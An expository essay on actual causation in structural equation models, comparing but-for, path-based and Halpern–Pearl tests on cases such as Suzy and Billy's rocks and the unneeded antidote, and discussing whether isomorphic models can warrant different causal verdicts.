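# Isomorphic causal models that receive different human causal verdicts

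## Causal models, tests for causes, and what makes two models isomorphic

Actual causation is the relation people report when they say that one particular event caused another, as in "Suzy's throw caused the window to shatter" or "faulty brakes caused last night's crash". It differs from general causation, as in "smoking causes lung cancer", which can be true even if a given smoker stays healthy. Courts often have to determine actual causation before they can assign responsibility, and philosophers since David Hume have tried to define it. Much of the work since 2000 starts with a causal model, a small mathematical object that represents which events depend on which, and looks for a rule that identifies causes from the model.

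That programme faces the problem of isomorphism. Two stories can have the same causal model, apart from the names of the variables, even though people call an event a cause in one story and deny that its counterpart is a cause in the other. A rule that uses only the model must give both events the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong. How serious this problem is depends on what belongs in a model, what the rules are, and what makes two models the same.

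### Variables, equations and interventions

A causal model consists of a set of variables, an equation for each dependent variable, and the actual values of the independent ones. A variable stands for a range of incompatible possibilities, often just whether or not some event occurs. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has two children, Suzy and Billy, who both hold rocks near a window. Suzy throws, Billy does not, and the window shatters. Let S be 1 if Suzy throws and 0 if she does not, let B do the same for Billy, and let W be 1 if the window shatters and 0 if it stays whole. The model is:

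S = 1, B = 0, W = max(S, B)

The function max picks the larger of two numbers, so W is 1 if at least one child throws. The equation covers every combination of S and B, including those that did not occur. W depends on S and B, but not the reverse, and Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, compare the equals sign to an assignment statement in a programming language. All the models below are acyclic, meaning that no variable depends on itself through a chain of others, so the values of the independent variables determine the values of all the rest.

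Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside. Formally, we replace the variable's equation with a constant, leave every other equation unchanged, and solve again. If we set S to 0 in the model above, W becomes 0, which means the window would not have broken if Suzy had not thrown. This is called but-for dependence, where the effect would not have occurred without the candidate cause. Lawyers also use it as a test of causation. Intervening on W leaves S and B unchanged, since breaking the window with a hammer does not make anyone throw a rock.

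Any test for actual causation has to combine the equations with what actually happened, because the equations alone do not identify the causes. B appears in the equation for W exactly as S does, yet Billy did nothing. But-for dependence is the simplest such test.

It fails when there is a backup. Suppose that Billy lets Suzy go first and will throw only if she does not. The model becomes:

S = 1, B = 1 − S, W = max(S, B)

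If S is set to 0, B becomes 1, so W is still 1. The window would have shattered without Suzy's throw, even though her throw plainly shattered it. Cases like this, in which a cause acts and thereby stops a backup from starting, are called early preemption.

David Lewis, who gave the counterfactual theory of causation its best-known form in 1973, answered that one event causes another if a chain of dependences links them. The shattering depends on Suzy's rock being in mid-air, because Billy has stood down by then, and the rock being there depends on her throw. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, objected that this test counts too many events as causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked if the boulder had not fallen, and would not have survived without ducking, but hardly anyone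 would say that the boulder's fall caused the hiker to survive.

### Dependence along a path

Hitchcock's alternative looks at separate paths. A path from X to Y is a sequence of variables, starting with X and ending with Y, in which each variable appears in the equation for the next. In the backup model S affects W along two paths, one direct and one through B, and the two influences cancel. The strict path test removes the cancellation:

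X = x is a cause of Y = y if there is a path from X to Y such that some change in X would change Y while every variable off the path keeps its actual value.

Hitchcock's own version of the test freezes only the off-path variables that lie on some other path from X to Y. This gives the same results, because the remaining variables either do not respond to X or do not affect Y. In the case of Suzy and her backup, B lies off the direct path and has the actual value 0. With B held at 0, setting S to 0 makes W equal to 0, so Suzy's throw passes the test. The equations determine which variables to freeze, so we can apply the test without first knowing that her throw caused Billy to hold back. The test therefore does not presuppose the notion of causation it is meant to explain.

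For the boulder, let F be 1 if it falls, D be 1 if the hiker ducks and L be 1 if the hiker lives:

F = 1, D = F, L = max(1 − F, D)

To test the direct path from F to L, we hold D at 1, and the hiker lives whatever the value of F. The path through D has no variable to hold fixed. If we set F to 0, the hiker does not duck but still lives. L does not depend on F along either path, so the fall is not a cause, despite the chain of dependences that troubled Lewis's theory.

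The strict path test has trouble with symmetric overdetermination, where two events occur together and each is sufficient for the effect. Let both rocks hit the window at the same moment:

S = 1, B = 1, W = max(S, B)

Billy's throw lies off the path from S to W and keeps its value of 1. The window then shatters whether or not Suzy throws, and by the same reasoning it shatters whether or not Billy does. Neither throw is a cause. Lewis thought that intuitions about such cases were too unclear to count for or against a theory, but many philosophers want both throws to come out as causes. For them Hitchcock offered a weaker test, the permissive path test:

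X = x is a cause of Y = y if there is a path from X to Y, and a choice of values for variables off the path, such that (i) setting those values leaves every variable on the path after X at its actual value, and (ii) with those values set, some change in X would change Y.

If B is set to 0, the window still shatters because Suzy throws, so clause (i) holds. With B at 0, changing S to 0 leaves the window intact, so clause (ii) holds too. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause, and by symmetry so is Billy's. Actual values always satisfy clause (i), so anything that passes the strict test also passes the permissive one. Hitchcock conceded that the permissive test was less intuitive and less well motivated than the strict one.

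### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a closely related definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. In the updated version of 2005, the candidate cause X = x may be one event or several together. It is an actual cause of an effect E when three conditions hold:

1. X = x and E both actually occur.
2. One can divide the variables into a group P, which includes X, and a group Q of all the others, and choose a non-actual value x′ for X and values q for the variables in Q, such that:
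   - (a) with X at x′ and Q at q, E does not occur;
   - (b) with X at its actual value, E occurs even if only some of the variables in Q take their values from q, and even if any of the variables in P go back to their actual values.
3. X contains nothing superfluous: no smaller part of it meets conditions 1 and 2.

The choice of Q, q and x′ is the witness for the causal claim, a non-actual setting in which the effect fails. (Halpern and Pearl also place background variables behind S and B to fix their values. That is bookkeeping and changes no verdict here.)

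In Halpern and Pearl's example, two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match is enough to burn it down. The equation is the same as for the two rocks. To test either match, we put the other in Q and set it to 0. With neither match, there is no fire, so (a) holds. With only the tested match, there is a fire, so (b) holds too, and each match is therefore a cause.

Clause (b) looks fussy, and each half of it answers to a particular case. The requirement about parts of Q comes from an example by Mark Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots a gun of his own:

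A = 1, B = 0, C = 1, Death = max(min(A, B), C)

A loaded the gun, B never fired, and C killed the prisoner, so loading the gun should not count as a cause. But if we set B to 1 and C to 0, the death depends on A, and the prisoner still dies when A is 1. These settings satisfy the permissive path test, which therefore wrongly counts A's loading as a cause, as the 2001 version of the definition did. The updated definition avoids this error. If we set only C to 0 and leave B at 0, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so (b) fails.

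The requirement about P deals with late preemption, where a backup has started but the effect occurs before it can finish. Suzy and Billy both throw, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Halpern and Pearl add a variable SH for whether Suzy's rock hits and a variable BH for whether Billy's rock hits an intact window:

S = 1, B = 1, SH = S, BH = min(B, 1 − SH), W = max(SH, BH)

To show that Billy's throw is a cause, one would try setting S to 0, so that the window depends on Billy's throw. But BH is on the path from Billy's throw to the window, and its actual value is 0. Resetting BH to 0 leaves the window intact even though Billy throws, so clause (b) fails and Billy's throw is not a cause. Suzy's throw is a cause, because setting B to 0 provides a witness.

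Halpern (2015) simplified the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* by allowing the variables in Q to take only their actual values. Clause (b) then holds automatically and drops out, so condition 2 requires only that changing X makes the effect fail with some set of variables frozen at their actual values. In late preemption, Suzy's throw is a cause because setting S to 0 makes the effect fail when BH is frozen at 0. No choice of frozen variables makes the effect depend on Billy's throw in this way.

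In the overdetermination case, the modified definition counts the conjunction "Suzy throws and Billy throws" as the cause, and each throw as part of a cause. Suzy's throw alone fails the test because B is 1 whether it is left free or frozen, so the window still shatters when only S is changed. Changing both S and B leaves the window whole. Halpern thinks that people often mean parts of causes when they say "causes", and he proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the updated one. He also considers it an advantage that the modified definition distinguishes overdetermination from cases where both events are needed. If the forest had needed both matches to burn, each match would have been a cause by itself, whereas the updated definition treats the two situations alike.

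Halpern proves that every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition counts a but-for cause as a cause. The strict path test can miss a but-for cause when a single event starts two processes that are each sufficient for the effect. Freezing either process at its actual value keeps the effect in place, so neither path shows any dependence. The following table gives each test's verdicts on the cases above, derived from the equations.

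| Candidate cause | But-for | Strict path | Permissive path | Updated (2005) | Modified (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw, with Billy as backup | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Either throw, when both rocks hit together | no | no | yes | yes | part of a cause |
| Suzy's throw, when her rock arrives first | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Billy's throw, when Suzy's rock arrives first | no | no | no | no | no |
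| Loading the gun that B never fires | no | no | yes | no | no |
| The fall of the boulder | no | no | no | no | no |

### When two models are the same

McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, uses the term "interpretation" for an assignment of possible real-world facts to the values of a model's variables. The interpretation connects S with Suzy, and it is separate from the model's mathematics. McDonald defines structural isomorphs as different situations that the same model can aptly represent under different interpretations.

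It is convenient to have the definition in terms of two models as well. Models M and N are isomorphic when one can match the variables of M one-to-one with the variables of N, and the values of each variable one-to-one with the values of its partner, in such a way that equations and actual values carry over. Write h(X) for the partner of a variable X and h(x) for the partner of a value x. Then:

- X is an independent variable of M exactly when h(X) is an independent variable of N. If the equation for Y in M is Y = f(X₁, …, Xₙ), then the equation for h(Y) in N is h(Y) = g(h(X₁), …, h(Xₙ)), where g(h(x₁), …, h(xₙ)) = h(f(x₁, …, xₙ)) for every choice of values.
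- If the actual value of X in M is x, the actual value of h(X) in N is h(x).

The matching of values is easy to overlook. The numbers 0 and 1 are only labels, and the formalism does not require 1 to stand for an event and 0 for its absence. A modeller can swap the values of the variable "Assassin poisons the coffee" and rename it "Assassin leaves the coffee alone". The equations will look different but describe the same dependences. So "does not poison" in one story may match "throws" in another, and some of the most troublesome pairs of stories depend on such a match.

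Hitchcock made such a match in 2001. In one of his stories a dog bites a terrorist's right hand; the terrorist tries to push a detonator with that hand, finds it useless, and pushes with the left hand a moment later. Leave out the dog and let R and K stand for a push with the right and the left hand, and E for the explosion:

R = 0, K = 1 − R, E = max(R, K)

In the boulder story, replace F by a variable N that is 1 if the boulder stays put:

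N = 0, D = 1 − N, L = max(N, D)

The models are the same except for names. The terrorist's failure to push with the right hand corresponds to the boulder's fall, and pushing with the left hand corresponds to ducking. The isomorphism poses no problem here, since neither the failure nor the fall seems to be a cause of the outcome.

Two models whose equations match can still fail to be isomorphic because their actual values differ. In the model where Billy is Suzy's backup, B = 1 − S and W = max(S, B). The rewritten boulder model has matching equations for its dependent variables, but S is actually 1 and N is actually 0. No other way of matching the variables removes this difference, because the window stays whole only if neither child throws, and the hiker dies only if the boulder falls and the hiker does not duck. "Suzy does not throw" must therefore correspond to "the boulder falls". Suzy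 did throw, which was enough by itself to break the window, whereas the boulder fell, so the event that would have been enough by itself for the hiker to survive did not occur. Since the two models are not isomorphic, a test can count Suzy's throw as a cause without counting the boulder's fall as one.

### Why a test must treat isomorphic models alike

Suppose a test for causes depends only on a model's variables, their equations and their actual values, not on their names. If h is an isomorphism from model M to model N, then X = x passes the test as a cause of Y = y in M exactly when h(X) = h(x) passes as a cause of h(Y) = h(y) in N.

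The proof first shows that corresponding interventions on M and N give corresponding solutions. Setting X to x′ in M and h(X) to h(x′) in N replaces one equation in each model with a constant. The constants correspond, and all the other equations still match. The independent variables therefore agree under h. Each remaining variable agrees if its predecessors do, so agreement extends down the order of dependence to every variable. The same holds for interventions on several variables at once.

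Each of the tests above refers only to actual values, paths, groups of variables and the results of interventions, joined by phrases such as "there is" and "for every part of". Because h is one-to-one and leaves nothing out, every path, group and setting in M has exactly one counterpart in N. So h maps each witness in M to a witness in N, and each failed attempt to a failed attempt. The inverse of h does the same from N to M, which completes the proof.

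The result also applies to other tests that use only the model, including refined versions of these that add a clause about subsets or grade causes by how many changes their witnesses need. A test could avoid the result by treating the value 1 differently from 0, on the ground that 1 stands for something happening. But that test would no longer depend only on the bare model, because it would also use information about which value of each variable means that an event occurs and which means that it doesn't.

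### Where the problem came from and what answers it allows

The lemma matters because verdicts on isomorphic stories sometimes differ, although they agree for the boulder and the detonator. Philosophers began to publish cases where they differ in the mid-2000s. Halpern traces the best-known example to Eric Hiddleston in 2005 and to Hitchcock, whose 2007 version has a bodyguard add an antidote to coffee that nobody has poisoned. Ned Hall's *Structural Equations and Causation*, also from 2007, has a parallel case of a threat that does not exist. Hall concluded that models of this kind lack a distinction between default states and departures from them.

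Four claims cannot all be true: the verdict on one story is correct, the opposite verdict on its counterpart is correct, the shared model is suitable for identifying causes in both stories, and causation depends only on what such a model contains.

Giving up an intuitive verdict can be reasonable. Hall treated intuitions about cases as defeasible evidence. On this view, the aim is to find a theoretically useful concept of causation, and firm intuitions are clues to that concept, but a good enough theory can overrule them. McDonald likewise treats agreement with vivid intuitions as a defeasible requirement, since an analysis that sharpens an unclear concept will probably depart from some of its ordinary uses. An isomorphic pair is still a harder problem for a theory than a single odd verdict. Adjusting a test to get one story right makes it get the other wrong, so a philosopher who revises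 a verdict has to say which one, and why people are wrong about that story in particular.

One can also deny that the model is apt, meaning suitable for reading off causes. A model may contain only true equations and still leave out something that matters, as the rock-throwing example shows. Without the variables for hits, the story in which Suzy's rock arrives first has the model S = 1, B = 1, W = max(S, B). This is also the model for two rocks that hit together, and, as Halpern notes, it is isomorphic to the model of the forest fire. People call Billy's throw a cause only when the rocks hit together, but nobody has concluded from this that causation involves norms. The usual response is that the small model omits which rock hit the window, and that adding the hit variables SH and BH restores the right verdicts.

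Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, extended this response to several other puzzles. One of them, taken from Brad Weslake, concerns a lamp and three switches, each of which can be set to −1, 0 or 1. The lamp lights if at least two switches share a position. Switch A is at 1 and the others are at −1, so the lamp is on, and A's setting seems irrelevant. A second lamp lights if at least one of the three positions is empty. With three switches and three positions, the two conditions always coincide, so both lamps have the same equation, yet it is reasonable to call A's setting a cause of the second lamp's lighting. Adding variables for the mechanism distinguishes the two lamps. Under the modified definition, A's setting is a cause if the model includes a variable for each position that records whether it is empty, but not if those variables instead record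 whether the position holds two or more switches. The added variables describe how the lamps work and carry no information about what is normal.

Adding variables does not by itself solve the problem. McDonald observes that many analyses, including Hitchcock's, require only one apt model in which the candidate passes the test. On such an analysis, an unwanted cause remains a cause unless there is also a reason to disqualify the smaller model. Adding variables can also create unwanted causes. Hitchcock found that if the boulder story includes a variable for whether the boulder is a metre from the hiker's head, the boulder's fall passes the strict path test as a cause of the hiker's survival. He excluded the variable because the test would then depend on the boulder appearing in front of the hiker without having fallen, a possibility too far-fetched to take seriously. Halpern and Pearl accept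 that causal claims hold only relative to a model, and think that people who disagree about causes should argue about which model is better. Anyone who responds to an isomorphic pair by adding a variable needs a reason for including it beyond the verdict it produces.

The remaining answer is to accept both verdicts and the model's variables, but deny that variables, equations and actual values are enough to determine what caused what. Something else must then distinguish the two stories, such as a label marking each value as default or deviant, or a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are. The lemma doesn't rule out such a theory, because models with matching equations can have different labels.

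## An unneeded antidote compared with two rocks hitting a window

The best-known isomorphic pair is symmetric overdetermination and bogus prevention. In the overdetermination story, described earlier, Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the window together, each hard enough to shatter it. In bogus prevention, a safeguard is in place against a threat that never arises.

Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, describes a case of bogus prevention. Assassin has a lethal poison and could put it in Victim's coffee, but has a change of heart at the last minute and doesn't. Bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee. The antidote is harmless by itself and would have neutralized the poison. Victim drinks the coffee and survives. Did the antidote cause Victim to survive?

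### One model for both stories

McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, writes a single model for the two stories, using the sign := for the equation of a dependent variable:

X = 1, Y = 1, Z := max(X, Y)

In the window story, X = 1 means Suzy throws, Y = 1 means Billy throws, and Z = 1 means the window shatters. In the coffee story, X = 1 means Assassin does not add poison, Y = 1 means Bodyguard adds the antidote, and Z = 1 means Victim survives. The equation gives the right outcome in both stories for all four settings of X and Y.

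| X | Y | Z | The window | The coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Both throw, and it shatters (actual) | No poison, antidote: Victim survives (actual) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Only Suzy throws, and it shatters | No poison, no antidote: Victim survives |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Only Billy throws, and it shatters | Poison, antidote: Victim survives |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither throws, and it stays whole | Poison, no antidote: Victim dies |

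Billy's throw therefore corresponds to the antidote, and Suzy's throw to Assassin's restraint. Hitchcock's own equations for the coffee look different, because A stands for poisoning, B for the antidote and D for death:

A = 0, B = 1, D = min(A, 1 − B)

These become the shared model when B is renamed Y and the values 0 and 1 are swapped in each of the other two variables, so that X = 1 − A and Z = 1 − D. Then Z = 1 − min(1 − X, 1 − Y) = max(X, Y).

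Some details of the coffee story are needed to preserve this match. Assassin has the poison in hand and gives up the plan only at the last minute, which makes a poisoning a serious possibility. Otherwise a critic could object to the setting X = 0, since Hitchcock, in *The Intransitivity of Causation*, required a model to leave out possibilities too remote to take seriously. Bodyguard must also act independently of Assassin, so in McDonald's version Bodyguard compulsively adds the antidote every morning. If Bodyguard added it only in response to poison, Y would depend on X and the equations would no longer match.

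### What each test implies

The five tests give the same verdicts for Billy's throw as they gave earlier for either of two rocks that hit together. They also give those verdicts for the antidote, because this model represents both the throw and the antidote as Y = 1.

The antidote fails the but-for test because Victim survives without it. It fails the strict path test because X is not on the only path from Y to Z, so X is held at 1, which means there is no poison in the coffee.

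The antidote passes the permissive path test and counts as a cause of Victim's survival under the 2005 definition. The witness is X = 0, where Assassin adds the poison and Victim's life depends on the antidote. Under the 2015 definition, which does not allow that setting, the antidote is only part of a cause. The whole cause is "Assassin adds no poison and Bodyguard adds antidote".

None of the five tests counts Billy's throw as a cause without also counting the antidote as one. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) point out in *Graded Causation and Defaults* that no definition based only on the equations could do so.

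The third row of the table makes the conflict easier to see. Suppose that only Billy throws in the window story and that Assassin does add the poison in the coffee story. Z then depends on Y in both stories. Billy breaks the window, and Bodyguard saves Victim's life. If X changes from 0 to 1, the window story gains a second rock, and Billy's rock still seems to help break the window. In the coffee story, the same change removes the poison, so the antidote has nothing to act on.

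### How firm the two verdicts are

In *Causal Models and Default*, Nappo (2016) holds that most competent speakers judge both throws to be causes. Hitchcock agrees that most people have this intuition, but counts Lewis as an exception. McDonald finds intuitions about overdetermination less vivid than the intuition about the antidote, though it still seems natural enough to treat the throws as equal and independent causes.

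Halpern and Hitchcock expect most people to deny that the antidote caused Victim's survival. Hitchcock thinks it would be very odd to say that Bodyguard prevented Victim's death, because Victim's life was never at risk. But he declines to say which intuitions are correct, and claims only that people are more strongly inclined to deny causation in this case than in overdetermination. These are philosophers' reports of their own reactions and those they expect from others, not survey results.

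Hitchcock's comparison case also uses coffee. Assassin and a second poisoner, Badgirl, add identical lethal doses of poison at the same time, and Victim dies. The model is again the maximum of two variables that are both 1, so the difference in verdicts does not depend on comparing a drink with a window.

The difference in verdicts might still come from comparing a death with a survival. Some philosophers deny that prevention is a kind of causation, but this does not explain the verdict that the unneeded antidote is not a cause. Whether or not we call prevention causation, an antidote prevents a death if the coffee is poisoned and prevents nothing if the coffee is harmless. A theory that separates prevention from causation still has to distinguish these two cases, and it faces the same difficulty if it classifies the harmless coffee by a test on the equations that overdetermining events also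 pass.

Another of Hitchcock's cases suggests that the kind of outcome matters to some extent. Suppose the coffee contains poison, and Bodyguard and an assistant each add enough antidote to neutralize it. With the poison taken as given, survival is the maximum of two variables that are both 1, as before. The match with the rocks requires both antidotes to act at once. If one goes in first, it neutralizes all the poison, and the case is closer to late preemption. Hitchcock concedes that it may seem counterintuitive to deny that either antidote caused the survival, but thinks people are less inclined to see causation here than with the two poisoners. So people's reluctance to credit the unneeded antidote may have two sources, the absence of any threat and the fact that the outcome is a survival, and the original pair of cases differs in both.

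### The argument from the pair

Let "structure" mean the variables, equations and actual values of a model. The argument that structure is not enough then runs as follows:

1. Billy's throw is a cause of the window's shattering.
2. Bodyguard's antidote is not a cause of Victim's survival.
3. The three-variable model is apt for both stories.
4. If that model is apt for both stories, and structure alone determines what causes what, then Billy's throw and the antidote are either both causes or both not causes.
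5. Therefore, structure alone does not determine what causes what.

Halpern and Hitchcock accept the conclusion, as do others who add normality rankings or default labels to the structure.

McDonald rejects premise 3, arguing that the model is not apt for the coffee case because it has no variable for whether the antidote neutralizes any poison.

A test that uses only structure must treat isomorphic models alike, but this doesn't establish premise 4, because a theory of causation may use several models of the same story. McDonald notes that one could require a cause to pass the test in every apt model, and attributes this approach to Hall. The antidote might then pass in the three-variable model and fail in a larger one, while Billy's throw passes in every apt model of the window case. Someone who takes this view can accept premise 3 and reject premise 4, but they still have to produce the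 larger model and explain why the window case has no apt model in which Billy's throw fails. In practice, they need much the same models and arguments as someone who rejects premise 3.

The remaining premises, 1 and 2, are the verdicts themselves. McDonald says the literature has uniformly blamed the model rather than the intuition that the stories differ. This is nearly right, but Halpern has moved towards revising a verdict.

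### Giving up one of the verdicts

Rejecting premise 1, that Billy's throw is a cause, seems the easier option because the intuition behind that premise is less firm. It also lets us keep the strict path test. In *The Intransitivity of Causation*, Hitchcock remarked that if the test's result for overdetermination is a shortcoming, Lewis's theory has the same one.

The drawback of the strict path test is that it leaves the shattering without a cause, even though two rocks hit the window. The 2015 definition avoids this by counting the two throws together as the cause. It must then also count Assassin's restraint and the antidote together as the cause of Victim's survival. Halpern finds that this "does not seem so unreasonable", since Victim would have died if Assassin had added the poison and Bodyguard had not added the antidote.

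This would remove the conflict if people described both stories in the same way. But Halpern counts it in favour of the 2015 definition that the antidote is not a cause, and defends the result for overdetermination by suggesting that people often use "cause" for what is strictly part of a cause. The antidote and Billy's throw are both parts of causes, and neither is a whole cause. To get the mixed verdict, we would have to count only whole causes for the coffee but include parts of causes for the window, and nothing in the shared model justifies the switch. Halpern grants that intuitions about the antidote may differ, suggests that an outcome people expected all along may not need a cause, and uses normality to capture that idea.

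Giving up the verdict about Billy's throw may not even settle the coffee story. X and Y are interchangeable in the model, so swapping them is an isomorphism from the model to itself. Any test that uses only structure must therefore treat Assassin's restraint and the antidote alike. Someone who thinks that Victim survived because Assassin held back, and not because of the antidote, faces a conflict even without the rock case. Halpern and Hitchcock introduce the problem of isomorphism with a conflict of this kind. A homeowner is away, the weather is hot and dry, the neighbour does not water the flowers, and they die. Either different weather or some watering would have saved them, but some philosophers count the weather as a cause of their death and not the neighbour's failure to water them.

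The alternative is to reject premise 2 and accept that the antidote was a cause of the survival. A defender of this view could say that the claim is true but misleading, because it implies that the person was in danger. "Billy's throw caused the window to shatter" has no such false implication, which would explain why people accept it more readily.

The difficulty is how many causes this lets in. Suppose that there are k poisons, that nobody uses any of them, and that Bodyguard adds a separate antidote to each. Let Xᵢ be 1 if poison i is absent and Yᵢ be 1 if its antidote is present. Then:

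Z := min(max(X₁, Y₁), …, max(Xₖ, Yₖ))

Every variable on the right has an actual value of 1. For any i, setting Xᵢ to 0 leaves Z at 1 and makes Z depend on Yᵢ, so each antidote passes the permissive path test. On the 2005 definition, every antidote Bodyguard adds is therefore a cause of Victim's survival, however many there are, even though nobody poisoned the coffee.

The measure of responsibility that Halpern developed with Hana Chockler does not make the unneeded antidote a more minor cause than a rock throw. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) explains that a cause has degree of responsibility 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed before the effect depends on it directly. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, each voter has degree 1/6, because five others must switch sides before one vote can decide the result. Billy's throw has degree 1/2, since only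 Suzy's throw has to change, and the antidote also has degree 1/2, since only Assassin's restraint has to change. With more events, the measure wrongly makes each useless antidote more responsible for the survival than each rock is for the broken window. If ten rocks hit the window together, each throw has degree 1/10, because the other nine must be removed. If Bodyguard adds ten antidotes against ten absent poisons, each antidote still has degree 1/2, because adding one poison is enough to make its antidote matter.

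A milder reply is that neither verdict is mistaken, because the two use "cause" in different senses. *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* distinguishes a notion of causation that ignores what is relevant or salient to us from one that takes it into account, and presents overdetermination as evidence that philosophers have conflated the two. This distinction may explain why intuitions about the throws are unsettled, but it would remove the conflict only if the verdicts agreed when "cause" was used in a single sense. Even if we ignore salience, Billy's rock still seems to have helped break the window, whereas the antidote had no poison to neutralize.

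Whether revising the verdict on overdetermination helps depends on what the theory is for. A theory of what causation is can treat intuitions as defeasible evidence and set aside the one about overdetermination, which is weak enough to be reasonable to reject. But a theory meant to predict what people will say has to account for that intuition, because people's judgments are the data. Hitchcock suspects that these judgments don't reflect a single coherent concept and that several factors pull them in different directions, so the 2007 paper tries to explain only why people are more inclined to call one event a cause than the other. The shared model can't explain even that, because any degree of causation calculated from it is the same for Billy's throw and the antidote.

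Rejecting premise 1 also helps with only this pair. Halpern and Hitchcock match another antidote story with a case of early preemption, in which an assassin poisons a drink that a backup would otherwise have poisoned. To handle that pair the same way, we would have to deny that the assassin's poison caused the death, which hardly anyone is willing to do.

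## Adding poison neutralization to the antidote model

The three-variable model of the coffee story has no variable for whether the antidote neutralizes any poison. In the story the antidote neutralizes none, which seems to be why people deny that it caused Victim to survive. The leading reply that doesn't appeal to norms or defaults is to add this variable.

The idea developed over several papers. Hitchcock wrote in 2007 that a model must include "enough variables to capture the essential structure" of a situation, though he handled the unneeded antidote with default values. McDonald reports that Weslake mentions a variable for neutralization and credits Hitchcock with the suggestion. Halpern and Hitchcock mentioned such a variable in a footnote and called it arguably preferable to their own solution, which relies on normality. According to McDonald, Blanchard and Schaffer argue in *Cause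 without Default* (2017) that the three-variable model is impoverished, and so not apt for the coffee story, because it leaves out essential structure. Halpern says they use this case and others to argue that a theory of causation does not need normality at all.

### The enriched model

Let N be 1 if the antidote neutralizes poison in the coffee and 0 if it does not. McDonald's enriched model is:

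X = 1, Y = 1, N := min(1 − X, Y), Z := max(X, N)

As before, X = 1 means that Assassin adds no poison, Y = 1 that Bodyguard adds the antidote, and Z = 1 that Victim survives. Neutralization requires both poison and antidote, so N is 1 only when X is 0 and Y is 1. Victim survives if the coffee contains no poison or the antidote neutralizes the poison.

| X | Y | N | Z | The coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
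| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No poison, antidote with nothing to neutralize: Victim survives (actual) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No poison, no antidote: Victim survives |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Poison, which the antidote neutralizes: Victim survives |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Poison, no antidote: Victim dies |

Z takes the same values as in the smaller model, because substituting the equation for N into the equation for Z gives max(X, min(1 − X, Y)), which equals the original max(X, Y). The enriched model is therefore what Halpern calls a conservative extension, meaning that if we set any of the old variables, the others take the same values as before.

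The new model allows new interventions, and Halpern stresses that adding a variable commits the modeller to them. The important one, which the smaller model cannot represent, sets N to 0 while X is 0 and Y is 1. The coffee then contains both poison and antidote, but they do not react, perhaps because the antidote is stale, so Victim dies.

### Why the antidote is no longer a cause

The antidote still fails the but-for test and the strict path test. With no poison in the coffee, changing Y makes no difference to anything.

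For the permissive path test, the only path from Y to Z now runs through N, and X is the only variable off that path. There are two values to try:

- With X at 1, N is 0 and Z is 1 whatever Y is. Victim's survival does not depend on the antidote, so clause (ii) fails.
- With X at 0, survival does depend on the antidote. But the antidote now neutralizes poison, so N changes from its actual value of 0 to 1. N is on the path, so clause (i) fails.

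In the three-variable model, the second setting changed nothing on the path, which is why the antidote passed.

The 2005 definition gives the same result, but the argument is longer. While X is 1, Victim survives whatever else happens, so a witness for Y = 1 must put X in the group Q and set it to 0. If N is in P, clause (b) requires Victim to survive with the antidote even when we return N to its actual value of 0. But with X and N both at 0, Victim dies, so (b) fails. If N is in Q, we fix its value, and survival no longer depends on Y. If we fix N at 1, Victim survives without the antidote and (a) fails. If we fix it at 0, Victim dies even with the antidote and (b) fails.

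Under the 2015 definition, off-path variables can take only their actual values, so there is never any poison and survival never depends on the antidote. In the smaller model, the antidote and Assassin's restraint together were a cause. Here the antidote is not even part of a cause, because the restraint is a cause by itself, as shown below, and under this definition a cause cannot contain anything superfluous.

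If Assassin adds the poison, the verdict reverses. X is then 0 and N is 1, and without the antidote N and Z would both be 0, so the antidote is a but-for cause of survival, as it should be. Halpern and Hitchcock explain the change by saying that the antidote counts as a cause only if it actually neutralized poison.

The new variable also deals with the multiplying antidotes of the previous section. Suppose there are k poisons and nobody uses any of them. Let Nᵢ := min(1 − Xᵢ, Yᵢ) for each poison, and let Z := min(max(X₁, N₁), …, max(Xₖ, Nₖ)). Survival depends on antidote i only if we set Xᵢ to 0, which changes Nᵢ from 0 to 1, so none of the k useless antidotes is now a cause.

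### Adding a variable to the window story

To separate the two stories, the reply must also leave Billy's throw a cause when both rocks hit together. A variable for whether Billy's rock hits the window does no harm. Call it H:

X = 1, Y = 1, H := Y, Z := max(X, H)

If Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's rock still hits, so H stays at 1 and the window still shatters. With X at 0, the shattering depends on Billy's throw. The throw passes the permissive path test and the 2005 definition, and is still part of a cause under the 2015 definition. Suzy's throw leaves H unchanged, unlike the absence of poison, which keeps N at 0.

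A less natural variable has the opposite effect. Let O be 1 if Billy's rock is the only one to hit the window. Then O := min(1 − X, Y) and Z := max(X, O). Both equations are true of the window story, and they have the same form as the equations for the coffee. With O in the model, Billy's throw fails every test and Suzy's becomes a cause. A corresponding variable for Suzy's rock would make Billy's throw the cause instead. So adding N is not justified just because its equation is true. Supporters of the reply also need a principle that requires N and excludes O, perhaps because being the only rock to hit is not a distinct event.

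### Assassin's restraint becomes a cause

The new variable also changes the verdict on Assassin. X now affects Z along two paths, one direct and one through N. To test the direct path, we hold N at its actual value of 0 and set X to 0. Z becomes max(0, 0) = 0, and Victim dies. Assassin's restraint therefore passes the strict path test, which it failed before. Under the 2015 definition, it is now a whole cause instead of part of one.

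| Test | Antidote, without N | Antidote, with N | Restraint, without N | Restraint, with N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | no | no | no | no |
| Strict path | no | no | no | yes |
| Permissive path | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Updated (2005) | yes | no | yes | yes |
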